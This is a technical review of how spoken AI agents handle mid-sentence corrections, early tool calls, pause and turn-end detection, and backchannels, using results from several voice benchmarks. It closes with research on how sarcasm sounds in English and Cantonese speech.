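A streaming agent processes speech as it arrives, so it can act too early even when the speaker doesn't pause. It can call `search_flights` as soon as it hears a destination, which saves time unless the caller changes the destination. The agent then has to detect that the new words contradict the search it has already made, discard the results and search again. This wastes only a few seconds, but if the agent has already booked a flight, the caller may have to pay a cancellation fee.

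Xu and colleagues use the term "commitment boundary" for the point at which an interpretation becomes a stored value, a plan or a request that software can execute. They note that this point need not coincide with the end of speech. For example, a caller may stop talking before the agent has heard enough to book a ticket.

### Corrections over a whole conversation

The data company Scale AI built a benchmark that tests whether models keep track of such changes. *Audio MultiChallenge* (Gosai, Vuong and colleagues, 2025) describes 452 English conversations between people and audio language models, each three to eight turns long. The 47 speakers improvised their side of the conversations, which totals 15 hours of speech.

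In Voice Editing, the part of the benchmark about corrections, speakers correct themselves mid-sentence, as in "Let's make it four yuccas, hmm no six", or change something they said in an earlier turn. In the last turn, the speaker usually asks for a summary or a new version with all the changes applied. The rest of the benchmark tests whether models retain details, follow earlier instructions and avoid contradicting themselves.

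Contributors collected the conversations by talking to GPT-4o Audio Preview or Gemini 2.5 Pro until the model made a clear mistake. In about two thirds of the attempts, they started from a plan that a group of AI models had written after searching for weaknesses. The scores can show which models handle difficult conversations better, but they don't measure how often a model fails in ordinary use, because every conversation in the benchmark caused at least one model to fail.

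The contributors then wrote yes-or-no criteria for the final answer, averaging nearly four per conversation. Each tested model receives the same conversation up to the last turn, with the user's turns as recordings and the assistant's as text, and produces only the final answer. Another model, o4-mini, checks the text of that answer against the criteria. Its judgments closely matched those of human graders, with an F1 of 0.94.

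An answer passes only if it meets every criterion, which makes the pass rate much lower than the share of details a model gets right. Gemini 3 Pro met 83% of the criteria in an average conversation but passed only 55% of the conversations. These are the pass rates of selected models when they answered in text:

| Model | Voice Editing | Whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, with thinking | 49.6% | 54.7% |
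| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with thinking | 43.6% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with thinking | 43.6% | 40.0% |
| Voxtral Small | 33.3% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26.5% | 26.1% |
| GPT Realtime | 22.2% | 23.5% |
| GPT-4o Audio Preview | 21.4% | 25.4% |
| Kimi-Audio | 5.1% | 13.7% |
| Gemma 3n | 1.7% | 15.5% |

Voice Editing had the lowest pass rate of any part, averaging 17.99% over all 20 combinations of model and output type. Models did worse when they had to answer in speech. GPT Realtime's rate fell from 22.2% to 17.1%, although the judge still read a text version of its answer.

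The paper lists 83 Voice Editing conversations and 117 about self-contradiction, but the leaderboard page, Scale Labs' *AudioMultiChallenge*, reverses the two numbers. The percentages fit the leaderboard's counts, since Gemini 3 Pro's Voice Editing score of 49.57% is 58 out of 117, and no whole number out of 83 gives that figure. With 117 conversations, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 9 points, so the top three models in the table may be equally good at Voice Editing.

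Corrections weren't the hardest part for every model, since Gemini 3 Pro did worse at avoiding self-contradiction (41.0%). Gosai and colleagues also sorted the Voice Editing criteria by whether they concerned something the speaker had changed. The stronger models met the criteria for changed details roughly as reliably as those for unchanged ones. Many of their failures therefore probably came from having to get a long list of details right, corrected or not.

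### Real and synthetic speech

Most tests of spoken requests use synthetic voices, which are cheaper than recording people. To find out what difference this makes, Gosai and colleagues transcribed the users' turns with Whisper, had a speech synthesizer read the transcripts aloud, and gave the synthetic speech to ten of the model configurations. They excluded conversations that depended on background sounds, tone of voice or interruptions, which left 385.

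When models answered in text, the average pass rate for Voice Editing rose from 30.2% with human speech to 33.7% with synthetic speech. When they answered in speech, it fell from 14.9% to 12.9%. Gosai and colleagues attribute the rise to the synthesizer's slower, more regular delivery but don't explain the fall.

The comparison changes the wording as well as the voice, because Whisper omits many disfluencies and the synthesizer often read a tidier version of what the person had said. Some transcripts may also have lost part of a correction, which would make the task harder rather than easier. Either way, the effect on Voice Editing was only a few points, much smaller than the differences between models.

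Some models were more sensitive to whether the speech was real or synthetic. On the full set of 385, GPT Realtime's pass rate in text rose from 24.2% to 29.4% with synthetic speech. All four Gemini configurations also did slightly better on synthetic speech, according to the paper's figures, although Siegel says in Scale's account of the benchmark that the best Gemini models did slightly better on real speech.

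### Higher scores since 2025

Newer models pass more of these conversations. Among models that answer in speech, OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 has the best result, 48.5%, which it reached in May 2026 at its highest reasoning setting. Its predecessor, GPT-Realtime-1.5, scored 34.7%. GPT-Realtime-2 is still first among models that speak in a more recent ranking by Scale Labs. When models that answer in text are included, the top three are Gemini 3.8 Flash at 60.4%, Salesforce's Launa Omni at 59.7% and Gemini 4 Argon at 58.4%. Each score has a margin of error of more than 4 points, so their order is uncertain.

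These figures cover the whole benchmark, so a higher total doesn't necessarily reflect better handling of corrections. According to Scale's breakdown, relayed by the newsletter Latent Space, GPT-Realtime-2 passed 85 of the 120 conversations that test following earlier instructions (70.8%), up from 44 (36.7%) for its predecessor. That is 41 of the 62 additional conversations it passed over the whole benchmark. The remaining 21 are spread over the other 332 conversations, an average gain of about 6 points, and Voice Editing accounts for only some of them.

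OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) presents the 13.8-point overall gain as evidence of better instruction following and control in live conversation. The breakdown supports the claim about instruction following, but it gives much weaker evidence that the model has become better at tracking corrections.

### Agents that have to act

Audio MultiChallenge gives a model the complete recording of each turn and evaluates only its answer. A live agent processes the request while the caller is still speaking, so it can take an irreversible action before the caller finishes. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents under these live conditions.

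Twelve people, some native English speakers and others from Korean and Russian backgrounds, read descriptions of situations and made the requests in their own words. Almost all used the built-in microphone of an ordinary device. The 100 recordings include fillers, pauses, hesitations, false starts and self-corrections. Each ends with 30 seconds of the speaker's real background noise instead of digital silence, to resemble live use.

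The requests concern travel, finance, housing and online shopping, and many need several tool calls. In one, the caller wants to convert 1,000 dollars to euros, pay a credit card from a different account and check the card's benefits. Simulated services return fixed answers immediately, so slow outside software can't affect the timing. To pass, an agent has to call exactly the expected tools and get every argument right. GPT-4o checks the arguments and accepts different date formats, common abbreviations and numbers within 5% of the right one. If a caller changes an amount only slightly, an agent that uses the old amount could therefore pass.

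Five of the six systems take in speech directly, and the other is a cascade of Whisper, GPT-4o and a speech synthesizer. In the table, "early" means before the caller had finished speaking. The last column gives the average time from the end of the request to the useful part of the reply.

| System | All requests passed | Self-corrections passed | Early tool calls | Early replies | Time to answer |
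|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime | 60% | 10 of 17 | 10.8% | 13.5% | 6.9 s |
| Gemini Live 3.1 | 54% | 6 of 17 | 16.9% | 19.2% | 4.3 s |
| Gemini Live 2.5 | 49% | 8 of 17 | 17.9% | 14.1% | 7.3 s |
| Cascade | 45% | 3 of 17 | – | 33.0% | 10.1 s |
| Grok | 43% | 5 of 17 | 41.6% | 25.5% | 6.7 s |
| Ultravox | 41% | 6 of 17 | 23.2% | 47.9% | 8.4 s |

Lin and colleagues say that 21 scenarios contain self-corrections, but the pass rates they publish, from 0.176 to 0.588, fit 17 recordings, not 21. Each recording therefore changes a system's pass rate by about 6 percentage points. GPT-Realtime passed 10 of the 17, which is compatible with a true pass rate of about 36% to 78%, and the cascade passed 3, which is compatible with 6% to 41%. Both systems processed the same recordings, so the gap of seven is more convincing than the overlapping ranges suggest. The four systems in between could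 easily rank differently on another set of recordings.

Lin and colleagues conclude that self-corrections remain difficult for every system, and even the best, GPT-Realtime, failed 7 of the 17 requests that contained them. But these requests were no harder for GPT-Realtime than others. It passed 59% of them, compared with 60% of all requests and 56% of requests with pauses. Gemini Live 3.1 did much worse with self-corrections, passing 35% of those requests compared with 54% overall, and the cascade had the largest drop, from 45% overall to 18%. Some of these drops may be due to the tasks themselves. The speakers didn't record fluent versions of the same requests, so an agent may have failed a request with a correction because the task needed three tool calls.

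### Tool calls that come too early

The effect of acting early is clearest in a recording where the caller changed the destination from Rome to Milan and the date from June 1 to June 3. Gemini Live 3.1 called its first tool 2.27 seconds before the caller finished and searched for flights to Rome. Grok made its first call 2.47 seconds before the caller finished and got none of the arguments right. GPT-Realtime waited until 2.55 seconds after the caller finished, and both its tool calls and its spoken reply were correct.

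Ultravox also made its tool call before the caller had finished, but only 0.18 seconds before, and its arguments were right. An early tool call does harm only when a correction is still to come. Ultravox failed instead by starting to talk 1.36 seconds before the end of the request, about updating a passport number.

The systems that call tools early are not always the ones that talk early. Grok made early tool calls in 42% of cases but started only 26% of its replies early, so it often worked in silence while the caller was still speaking. Ultravox started almost half of its replies early, usually with an empty phrase such as "let me check on that", but made its first tool call later than any other system, on average 6 seconds after the request ended. An interruption is annoying but tells callers that the agent has begun, whereas they can't object to a silent search for the wrong city because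 they don't know it is happening.

Gemini Live 3.1 made this problem worse by giving no spoken reply to 22 of the 100 requests, and in 19 of those cases it had called tools anyway. It was silent most often on hard requests, failing to reply to nearly half of them. Someone who had corrected a booking would then not know whether the agent had booked anything, or for which day.

In September 2026, OpenAI tested its full-duplex model GPT-Live-1 on spoken requests containing natural pauses, hesitations and self-corrections. The test gave one score for the sequence of tool calls and another for how well the spoken answer matched what the caller wanted. A text model called Terra, at low reasoning effort, did the work behind the conversation, so the scores apply to the two models together and could change if GPT-Live-1 were paired with a different text model. Each score combines all the kinds of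 disfluency, so neither shows how often the system acts on a value the caller has taken back.

Splitting the work between two models adds a step where a correction can be lost. If the caller says "make that Boston" after GPT-Live-1 has handed over the request for New York, the voice model has to pass on the change, and the text model has to apply it before it makes a booking. OpenAI opened an updated version, GPT-Live-1.1, to developers in November 2026. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI向开发者开放GPT-Live-1.1语音模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI describes it as more reliable with letters and numbers. This should help when a caller corrects a reference number, because one wrong digit can open someone else's order.

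### Why the same cascade did well on scripted speech

The cascade's result of 3 out of 17 is surprising, because the same pairing of Whisper and GPT-4o kept an average of 95% of its accuracy on fluent speech across all kinds of disruption in VOCALBENCH-DF, the test with synthetic disfluencies described earlier. The two tests differ in several ways, some of which explain the gap better than others.

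One difference is that VOCALBENCH-DF used synthetic voices. In Audio MultiChallenge, switching from human to synthetic speech changed Voice Editing results by 2 to 4 points. Those results come from audio language models, and a cascade might be more sensitive to the switch, but the effect would have to be many times larger to explain most of the gap.

Whisper may also have lost the corrections while transcribing, since real corrections are messier than scripted ones. But Gosai and colleagues also tested cascades on real speech, using the large version of Whisper, and these did fairly well:

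| Language model | Given the sound directly | Given Whisper's transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 55.6% | 49.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.5% | 45.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with thinking | 41.6% | 45.7% |
| GPT-5 | – | 51.2% |
| GPT-4o | – | 28.6% |

The closest comparison for GPT-4o is GPT-4o Audio Preview, which scored 27.3% when given the audio. The figures cover the 385 conversations from every part of the benchmark, so a loss confined to Voice Editing could be larger than they suggest. Still, they show that a transcript made from the complete recording usually keeps enough information for a language model to work with.

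Scoring accounts for part of the gap. A question such as "Which African country has the largest population?" has one answer, and a model can find it even if the transcript gets a word or two wrong. A chain of tool calls has many arguments, and one error fails the whole request. If an agent gets each argument right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it gets five in a row right only 59% of the time. But the same rule applied to all six agents and all kinds of disfluency. The cascade passed 45% of the requests with fillers and 18% of those with self-corrections, so strict scoring can't explain why it did so much worse on self-corrections.

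The remaining difference is that the cascade in Full-Duplex-Bench-v3 worked live, while in the other two tests Whisper received a complete recording that included the correction. In a live call, the system has to decide when to stop listening and transcribe. Lin and colleagues suggest that Whisper finalized the first version of the request before the correction arrived, so GPT-4o never received the new value.

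The timing figures support this. A third of the cascade's replies began before the caller had finished. A cascade can't reply until it has transcribed something and passed it on, so in those cases it must have acted on part of a request. In the recording about Rome and Milan, it called its first tool 1.79 seconds after the caller had stopped and still used Rome, so the word "Milan" had either not reached GPT-4o or not changed what it was already doing.

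A cascade that stops listening too soon can also fail even if it understands the correction. Suppose GPT-4o searches for flights to Rome, then receives the second half of the request and searches for flights to Milan. The request fails because the scoring rule requires exactly the expected tool calls and the Rome search is an extra one, though the caller might be satisfied.

Live operation is therefore the most likely main cause, and strict scoring makes its effects more visible. Running the 17 recordings through the same cascade as complete files would test this. If most of them then passed, the problem would be how the system decides that the caller has finished, but if they still failed, Whisper's transcripts should be checked for errors.

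### What thinking first buys

Reasoning before answering, which developers also call thinking, could help a model keep track of corrections. The model might list each value in the order the speaker gave it and mark those that no longer apply. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 51 of the 117 Voice Editing conversations with thinking and 31 without it. MiMo-Audio, a smaller model that anyone can download, passed 13 with thinking and 14 without, so the benefit depends on how well a model reasons.

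Models for live conversation show a similar gain on the whole benchmark. Google reports, from tests run by Scale AI, that Gemini 3.1 Flash Live scored 36.1% with high thinking and 26.8% with minimal thinking. GPT-Realtime-2 scored 48.5% at its highest setting, compared with 37.6% for the entry that doesn't specify a setting.

Higher settings make the model slower to reply. According to *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, GPT-Realtime-2 takes 1.12 seconds to begin speaking at its minimal setting and 2.33 seconds at its high setting, which is not its highest. OpenAI's default is the low setting, so callers may often reach a weaker version of the model than the top-ranked one. Developers can have the model say something like "let me check that" to cover the delay, but if the caller is still mid-sentence, the phrase interrupts them, as Ultravox did.

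Thinking helps only if the model does it before acting. Gemini Live 3.1's Rome search was reasonable given what the caller had said by then, and no amount of reasoning about those words would have produced "Milan".

### What waiting buys

An agent can avoid that mistake by holding back the tool call, at the cost of a slower answer to everyone who doesn't change their mind. A simple calculation shows when this is worth it. Let *s* be the time an early call saves, *p* the chance that the caller then corrects a value in it, and *c* the time it takes to undo a wrong call. Waiting is better on average when

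$$p\,c > s$$

Suppose an early call saves 2 seconds and the caller corrects a value in one request out of ten, close to the share of utterances with self-corrections in the studies mentioned earlier. Waiting then saves time on average if undoing a wrong call takes more than 20 seconds. Repeating a flight search takes less than that, so an agent might as well start searching early and discard the results if necessary. Canceling a ticket takes much longer and may cost money, so the booking should wait until the request is complete, and perhaps until the caller has confirmed it.

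Limited evidence from real agents is consistent with this. Among the five systems that take in speech directly, GPT-Realtime made the fewest early tool calls and passed the most self-correction tests, while Grok made the most early calls and passed the fewest tests. However, the models differ in other ways that could also explain this pattern. A proper test would vary only the delay within a single agent.

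Instead of waiting, an agent can keep its early work in a form it can revise. Xu and colleagues describe older dialogue systems that stored each partial interpretation as a unit linked to whatever depended on it. When a later word changed one unit, the change spread to everything linked to it. In such a system, replacing "New York" with "Boston" would automatically invalidate the search for New York flights. A single large model that handles speech, decisions and tool calls has no explicit links like these unless its developers add them, so it may be hard to tell which actions a correction should undo.

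Developers also need to check more than the agent's reply. In the recording about Rome and Milan, the automatic judge gave Grok's spoken reply full marks although every tool-call argument it had sent was wrong. OpenAI's guide to evaluating voice agents recommends comparing the corrected request with the tool call and its arguments, the final state of the account or booking, and the spoken confirmation. The final state needs its own check because an agent can respond to "make that Boston" by booking a second flight without cancelling the one to New York.

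## Pauses mistaken for the end of a turn

If a voice agent searches for flights to New York before the caller says "make that Boston", it may have mistaken a pause for the end of the caller's turn. End-of-turn detection has traditionally relied on silence, which is a poor guide because people often pause longer within a turn than between turns.

### How long people pause

Jiang, Sanabria and colleagues (2026), in *TurnBench*, measured the silences within and between turns in 30 hours of English conversation between pairs of voice actors. The median pause within a turn lasted 0.51 seconds. When one person stopped before the other started, the median gap was 0.38 seconds. The figures for the Switchboard telephone calls were almost the same, at 0.51 and 0.36 seconds. A half-second silence is therefore longer than most gaps between speakers, but about half of the pauses within a turn are even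 longer.

In 64% of the speaker changes in these recordings, and 43% of those in Switchboard, the second person started before the first had finished. Even with interruptions excluded, listeners started a median of 0.15 seconds before the end, so they must have predicted it from the words and prosody rather than waited for silence.

### Silence thresholds

The simplest end-of-turn detector combines a voice-activity detector with a timer. The voice-activity detector labels each short stretch of sound as speech or not speech. The timer starts when speech stops and resets if it resumes. When the timer reaches a set length, the system treats the turn as finished and starts preparing a reply.

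Suppose a caller says "Book me a flight to Boston", pauses for 0.8 seconds, says "on, um", pauses for 1.1 seconds, and finishes with "Friday morning". These are the results with two thresholds, if the caller keeps talking regardless of what the agent does:

| Time | Caller | 500 ms threshold | 1,500 ms threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0–1.8 s | "Book me a flight to Boston" | Listens | Listens |
| 1.8–2.6 s | Silence | Closes the turn at 2.3 s | Waits |
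| 2.6–3.3 s | "on, um" | Starts a new turn | Listens |
| 3.3–4.4 s | Silence | Closes the turn at 3.8 s | Waits |
| 4.4–5.3 s | "Friday morning" | Starts a new turn | Listens |
| From 5.3 s | Silence | Closes the turn at 5.8 s | Closes the turn at 6.8 s |

The shorter threshold splits the request into three. The agent may ask "What day?" just as the caller is getting to the day, and the second piece, "on, um", contains nothing the agent can act on. The longer threshold keeps the request whole, but the reply can't begin until 1.5 seconds after the caller finishes, about four times the median gap between turns in human conversation. That delay follows every turn, even a plain "yes". Over 20 turns, the longer threshold adds 20 seconds of silence compared with the shorter one. It still fails if the caller needs two seconds to find a reference number, or has a long block while stuttering.

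The voice-activity detector has its own confidence threshold for classifying a sound as speech. In *DuplexWorld*, Bhosale, Rajgarhia and colleagues (2026) found that the default of 0.5 was too high for some of their synthetic callers. One voice never triggered the agent in 27 sessions, and in 67 of 128 simulated calls the agent greeted the caller and then fell silent. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 largely solved the problem.

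### Detectors that use words and prosody

When a speaker pauses after "on, um", the words alone show that more is coming. A pause after "Book me a flight to Boston" is harder to interpret because the request is already complete. A detector then needs other evidence, such as whether the speaker's pitch fell at the end.

Voxtral Transcribe Realtime 3 has a separate output, or prediction head, for distinguishing a pause from the end of a turn. Mistral calls the head's predictions "semantic" voice-activity detection, and the system converts them into end-of-turn predictions. Like the rest of the model, the head uses only past sound, so it has to predict whether the caller will continue.

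OpenAI's Realtime service lets developers choose between a detector that uses only silence and a semantic one that waits longer when the wording seems unfinished. Jiang and colleagues tested both, along with 12 other systems, on 116 conversations. A response counted as correct if it came between 0.25 seconds before the end of a turn and 3 seconds after. A response during a mid-turn pause counted as a false alarm.

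| System | Ends of turn detected | False alarms in mid-turn pauses | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, silence only | 95.5% | 52.5% | 0.28 s |
| OpenAI, semantic | 30.3% | 1.8% | 0.79 s |
| SmartTurn v3 | 75.2% | 4.7% | 1.02 s |
| VAP | 84.5% | 5.5% | 0.37 s |
| Gemini 3.1 Live | 65.7% | 2.2% | 1.23 s |
| Moshi | 23.3% | 4.4% | 0.70 s |

OpenAI's silence-only detector responded in more than half of the mid-turn pauses. OpenAI's semantic detector almost never did, but it missed 70% of the real endings, some perhaps because it waited more than three seconds. SmartTurn, an openly available detector, estimates the probability that a turn is complete. VAP (voice activity projection), a research model, predicts which of the two speakers will be talking in the next few moments, which is closer to what human listeners seem to do. VAP had the best balance of the 14 systems between staying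 silent in pauses and detecting real endings.

The comparison somewhat favors the research models, because Jiang and colleagues retrained some of them on similar conversations but tested the commercial systems as sold. The delays for Gemini and Moshi, which answer in speech, also include the time they took to produce a reply.

### Full-duplex models still have to judge a pause

A full-duplex model decides continuously whether to speak, so it needs no separate end-of-turn detector. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, a DeepLearning.AI commentary on OpenAI's GPT-Live, argues that this makes guessing whether a pause means the speaker is done "redundant". But the model can still mistakenly speak during a pause or stay silent after the speaker has finished.

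The first Full-Duplex-Bench, from 2025, measured how often early models mistook a pause for the end of a turn. It has 727 short clips. The user pauses during a turn in 353 of them, finishes a turn in 119, and interrupts in 200. The other 55 give the model a chance to make a listener sound such as "mhm", which linguists call a backchannel. *DiffuPlex* (2026) lists the interruptions and 137 of the pauses as synthetic, and the rest as coming from recorded conversations.

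The main score is the share of clips in which the model takes the turn. It should be low for pauses and high for finished turns. *SteerablePlex* (2026) reports this score for older and newer models, and the table shows the results for recorded speech. The last column is the finished-turn score minus the pause score.

| Model | Takes the turn during a pause | Takes the turn after a finished turn | Difference (points) |
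|---|---|---|---|
| Moshi | 98.0% | 94.1% | −3.9 |
| dGSLM | 93.5% | 97.5% | 4.0 |
| Freeze-Omni | 48.1% | 33.6% | −14.5 |
| Gemini Live | 31.0% | 65.5% | 34.5 |
| PersonaPlex | 71.8% | 98.3% | 26.5 |
| SteerablePlex | 50.0% | 100% | 50.0 |

A model that couldn't tell a pause from the end of a turn would speak about equally often at both, so the difference between the two rates would be near zero. Moshi, one of the first full-duplex speech models, comes close to this, since it spoke after 94.1% of finished turns and in 98% of the pauses. SteerablePlex, the paper's own model, was the best at telling the two apart but still spoke in half of the pauses.

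Moshi also took the turn after every interruption, but its replies got an average rating of 0.8 out of 5, compared with 3.4 for Gemini Live. Dong, Tan and colleagues (2026) argue in *DuplexAct* that the rates in such benchmarks record whether a behavior occurs, not whether it succeeds, so a well-placed "mhm" counts the same as a disruptive one.

### Telling "mhm" from an interruption

While the agent is talking, a sound from the caller may be an interruption, meaning "stop", or a backchannel, meaning "go on". Jiang and colleagues note that the two can't be told apart when they begin. OpenAI's silence-only mode reacted after a median of 0.18 seconds but treated 46% of backchannels and noises as interruptions. VAP took almost a second, which cut that figure to 11%, and it still caught 94.5% of the real interruptions. Even that was faster than the people in the recordings, who kept talking for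 a median of 1.48 seconds after someone interrupted them.

*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, March 2026) tested how commercial agents handle these sounds during customer-service calls. The benchmark, published by the company Sierra and Princeton University, has 278 tasks in retail, air travel and telecoms, such as exchanging an item or changing a flight. A language model writes the caller's words and a synthesizer speaks them. The caller and the agent exchange audio in steps of 200 milliseconds, so both can talk at once. While the agent is speaking, a language model decides every two seconds whether the caller should interrupt and whether to say something like "mm-hmm".

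The "clean" calls have American voices and no interruptions. The "realistic" ones add various accents, noise, interruptions, "mm-hmm", coughs and remarks to other people. The figures are for realistic calls except where marked.

| Measure | OpenAI GPT-Realtime-1.5 | Google Gemini Live 2.5 | xAI Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interruptions by the agent per 100 caller turns, clean calls | 1 | 7 | 44 |
| Interruptions by the agent per 100 caller turns | 14 | 21 | 84 |
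| Caller turns answered | 100% | 81% | 91% |
| Stopped within 2 s when the caller interrupted | 100% | 56% | 75% |
| Kept talking after "mm-hmm" | 2% | 85% | 93% |
| Ignored coughs and similar sounds | 5% | 34% | 58% |
| Ignored remarks to someone else | 10% | 45% | 21% |
| Tasks completed | 35% | 26% | 38% |

OpenAI's model stopped for every interruption because it stopped for almost any sound. A caller who said "mm-hmm" to show they were following would cut off the explanation. Google's model usually continued after "mm-hmm", but kept talking through 44% of real interruptions. Grok interrupted callers far more often here than in Full-Duplex-Bench-v3, where about a quarter of its replies came early, so these rates depend heavily on the test.

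In another test, Ray and colleagues added only the interruptions, "mm-hmm", coughs and side remarks to the clean retail calls. Task completion fell from 71% to 57% for OpenAI and from 45% to 33% for Google. It rose from 48% to 52% for xAI, but with 114 tasks that is about five calls and could be chance. The callers were synthetic and more patient than real ones.

OpenAI's later turn-based model, GPT-Realtime-2.1, may handle these sounds better. *DuplexAct-Bench* (Xing, Ding and colleagues, September 2026) tested 12 systems on English and Chinese speech. Without special instructions, GPT-Realtime-2.1 passed every trial in which the user spoke without meaning to interrupt. But a model could pass some of these trials by stopping and then resuming, so the result doesn't show that GPT-Realtime-2.1 keeps talking through an "mm-hmm". When users did interrupt, it stopped and gave a suitable answer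 48% of the time, the best result of the 12 systems.

### How an inactive agent can score well

DuplexWorld (Bhosale et al., August 2026) used a simulator like τ-Voice's to hold 3,825 conversations with five commercial systems. Most were calls about banking, insurance, travel, healthcare or deliveries. In the rest, the agent guided a pedestrian through a city by phone.

The turn-taking score is the average of ratings from 0 to 1 for the timing of each change of speaker, but a call gets zero if the agent leaves any of the caller's turns unanswered. A separate selectivity score is the share of coughs and side remarks, about ten per call, that the agent correctly ignored. Simulated callers also made sounds like "mhm", but neither score measures how well the agent responded to them.

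GPT-Realtime-2.1 had the best turn-taking score, 0.65, but ignored only 41% of the distractions. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live ignored 74% but had the worst turn-taking score, 0.39, because it paused to call tools and those silences count as poor timing.

Amazon's Nova 2 Sonic ignored at least 96% of distractions in every setting, and its turn-taking score of 0.57 was well above Gemini's. But it completed only 1.1% of its tasks, compared with 39.8% for Gemini and 49.0% for Grok, the most successful system. In more than half of the customer-service calls, Nova made no tool calls. Its scores on distractions and turn-taking may partly reflect this inactivity, since an agent that does and says little will rarely fall silent to look something up and will ignore most coughs.

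Nova's turn-taking score fell to 0.06 when it had to guide a pedestrian. The pedestrian kept walking and reporting what was there, and most of Nova's calls scored zero because it left reports unanswered. Amazon's limit on session length also cut some of these calls short. Across all the customer-service calls, turn-taking scores had almost no correlation with task success (−0.06), so a good score is little evidence of an agent's usefulness without a measure of completed work.

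### What GPT-Live-1 changed

ChatGPT's earlier Advanced Voice Mode waited for silence before responding, so a brief pause or background noise could make it interrupt, as OpenAI acknowledged in July 2026. GPT-Live-1, its full-duplex replacement, chooses many times a second whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or call a tool. It can say "mhmm" while the user is talking, and according to OpenAI, it waits when someone stops to think.

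OpenAI's first evidence came from people who compared the two systems in matched conversations of five to ten minutes and preferred GPT-Live-1 75.7% of the time. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* points out that all the comparisons OpenAI published in July were with its own earlier system.

When OpenAI opened GPT-Live-1 to developers in September, it reported that the model scored 30 percentage points higher than GPT-Realtime-2.1 on Full Duplex Bench, in a test OpenAI ran itself. The benchmark covers pauses, finished turns, interruptions and backchannels, so a model can gain many points overall by responding more reliably after finished turns, even if it still cuts into pauses. The overall gain therefore doesn't show how much less often GPT-Live-1 interrupts someone who is thinking.

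According to the language-tutoring company Speak, its tutor interrupted learners almost 80% less often in early tests of GPT-Live-1 than with older turn-based systems, because it waited longer while they were thinking. Tutoring is a demanding use because people speaking a new language often stop to search for words. But the result comes from a customer and appears in OpenAI's launch announcement. It is also a relative figure, so it doesn't measure how often the tutor still interrupts. A fall from 50 interruptions an hour to 10 is an 80% reduction, and so is a fall from 5 to 1.

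OpenAI also says that GPT-Live will stay quiet if the user asks it to. Xing and colleagues tested this ability in two older models, OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Native Audio. When the request came during the conversation, GPT-Realtime-2.1 stayed silent in 4% of trials and Gemini in 80%.

Xing and colleagues and Dong and colleagues both tested GPT-Realtime-2.1, but neither group tested GPT-Live-1 or Google's Gemini 3.8 Live. DuplexAct would be a good test of these newer models because more than half of its 4,691 test cases come from real conversations. It checks first whether a model stays silent until the user has finished speaking, and then whether the reply accounts for what the user said after the pause.

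## How sarcasm is signaled in speech

An agent can let a caller finish and transcribe every word correctly, but still misunderstand "Great, another meeting", because the caller may be pleased or may mean the opposite. Cheang and Pell (2008), in *The sound of sarcasm*, define verbal irony as an expression whose intended meaning differs from its usual meaning or is the opposite of it. Sarcasm is irony that expresses a negative or critical attitude toward a person or event. Telling a friend who has just won a race "you're so slow" is ironic, but it isn't sarcasm because it is a compliment.

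### Words, delivery and situation

Listeners can draw on the words, the way the speaker says them and what they know about the situation. A change in any of these can change how they take the remark:

| Evidence | Suggests the speaker is sincere | Suggests the speaker is sarcastic |
|---|---|---|
| Words | "Great, another meeting would help" | "Great, yet another thrilling meeting" |
| Delivery | Quick and lively | Slow, low and flat |
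| Situation | A client has asked a salesperson to meet again | The speaker has already had four meetings that day |

None of this evidence is conclusive. The salesperson may sound flat because they are tired, and the person who has had four meetings may exaggerate the cheerful tone instead of dropping it.

Some phrases suggest sarcasm in almost any tone of voice. Lan and Mok (2025), in *Acoustic Cues in the Production and Perception of Cantonese Sarcasm*, give "thanks a lot" as an English example. Kreuz and Roberts (1995) varied exaggeration in short scenarios and found that it, too, was sometimes enough to suggest irony. They warned that researchers may have credited tone of voice with an effect that comes from exaggerated wording.

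Delivery matters most when the words are neutral. Cheang and Pell describe a 2002 experiment in which Bryant and Fox Tree took sarcastic and non-sarcastic remarks from live radio. The two kinds of remark did not clearly differ when written down without context, but people who heard the recordings rated the sarcastic ones as more sarcastic. Yadavalli and colleagues likewise found that the audio of an isolated sentence reveals far more about sarcasm than its text.

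A recording may not include the situation the speaker is responding to. For example, a listener can't tell from the sound of "Great, another meeting" how many meetings the speaker has already had.

### Speed and pitch

To find out what sarcasm sounds like, researchers usually have people say the same sentence sarcastically and sincerely, then compare the recordings. Cheang and Pell recorded six young English speakers. Each speaker responded to a line on a card, such as "That horrid woman smokes a pack a day", with a reply such as "Is that so; she is a healthy lady". Other replies were only a stock phrase ("Is that so?") or only a sentence ("She is a healthy lady"). Sixteen listeners then labeled each of the 576 recordings as sarcastic, humorous, sincere or neutral. Cheang and Pell analyzed the 489 recordings on which at least half the listeners agreed, and used the listeners' label even if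 the speaker had intended something else.

Sarcastic replies had a lower average pitch than sincere ones in all three forms. In the stock phrases, women's average pitch fell from 224 hertz when sincere to 194 when sarcastic, and men's fell from 163 to 136. The drop was about two and a half semitones for women and three for men. A semitone is the step between neighboring piano keys. Sarcastic stock phrases were also much slower, at 2.8 syllables a second instead of 4.0 for women and 2.6 instead of 3.9 for men. In the longer replies, sarcastic speech was only slightly slower, and the difference was not statistically reliable.

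A year later, the same researchers got a different result for pitch in Cantonese. In *Acoustic markers of sarcasm in Cantonese and English* (Cheang and Pell, 2009), six Cantonese speakers raised their pitch when sarcastic. Lan and Mok repeated the comparison with 18 speakers in Hong Kong, who heard a short recorded scenario, saw a picture and responded with a sentence such as "you're very smart". This table compares their sarcastic and sincere versions. The differences are in standard deviations, which measure how much each speaker's voice varied across all the recordings.

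| Change in sarcastic speech | Average difference | Speakers who made it (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Slower | 1.05 | 17 |
| Lower average pitch | 0.79 | 13 |
| Quieter | 0.39 | 10 |
| Clearer voice, with less breath or roughness | 0.37 | 12 |
| More variation in loudness | 0.32 | 9 |
| Narrower pitch range | 0.22 | 6 |

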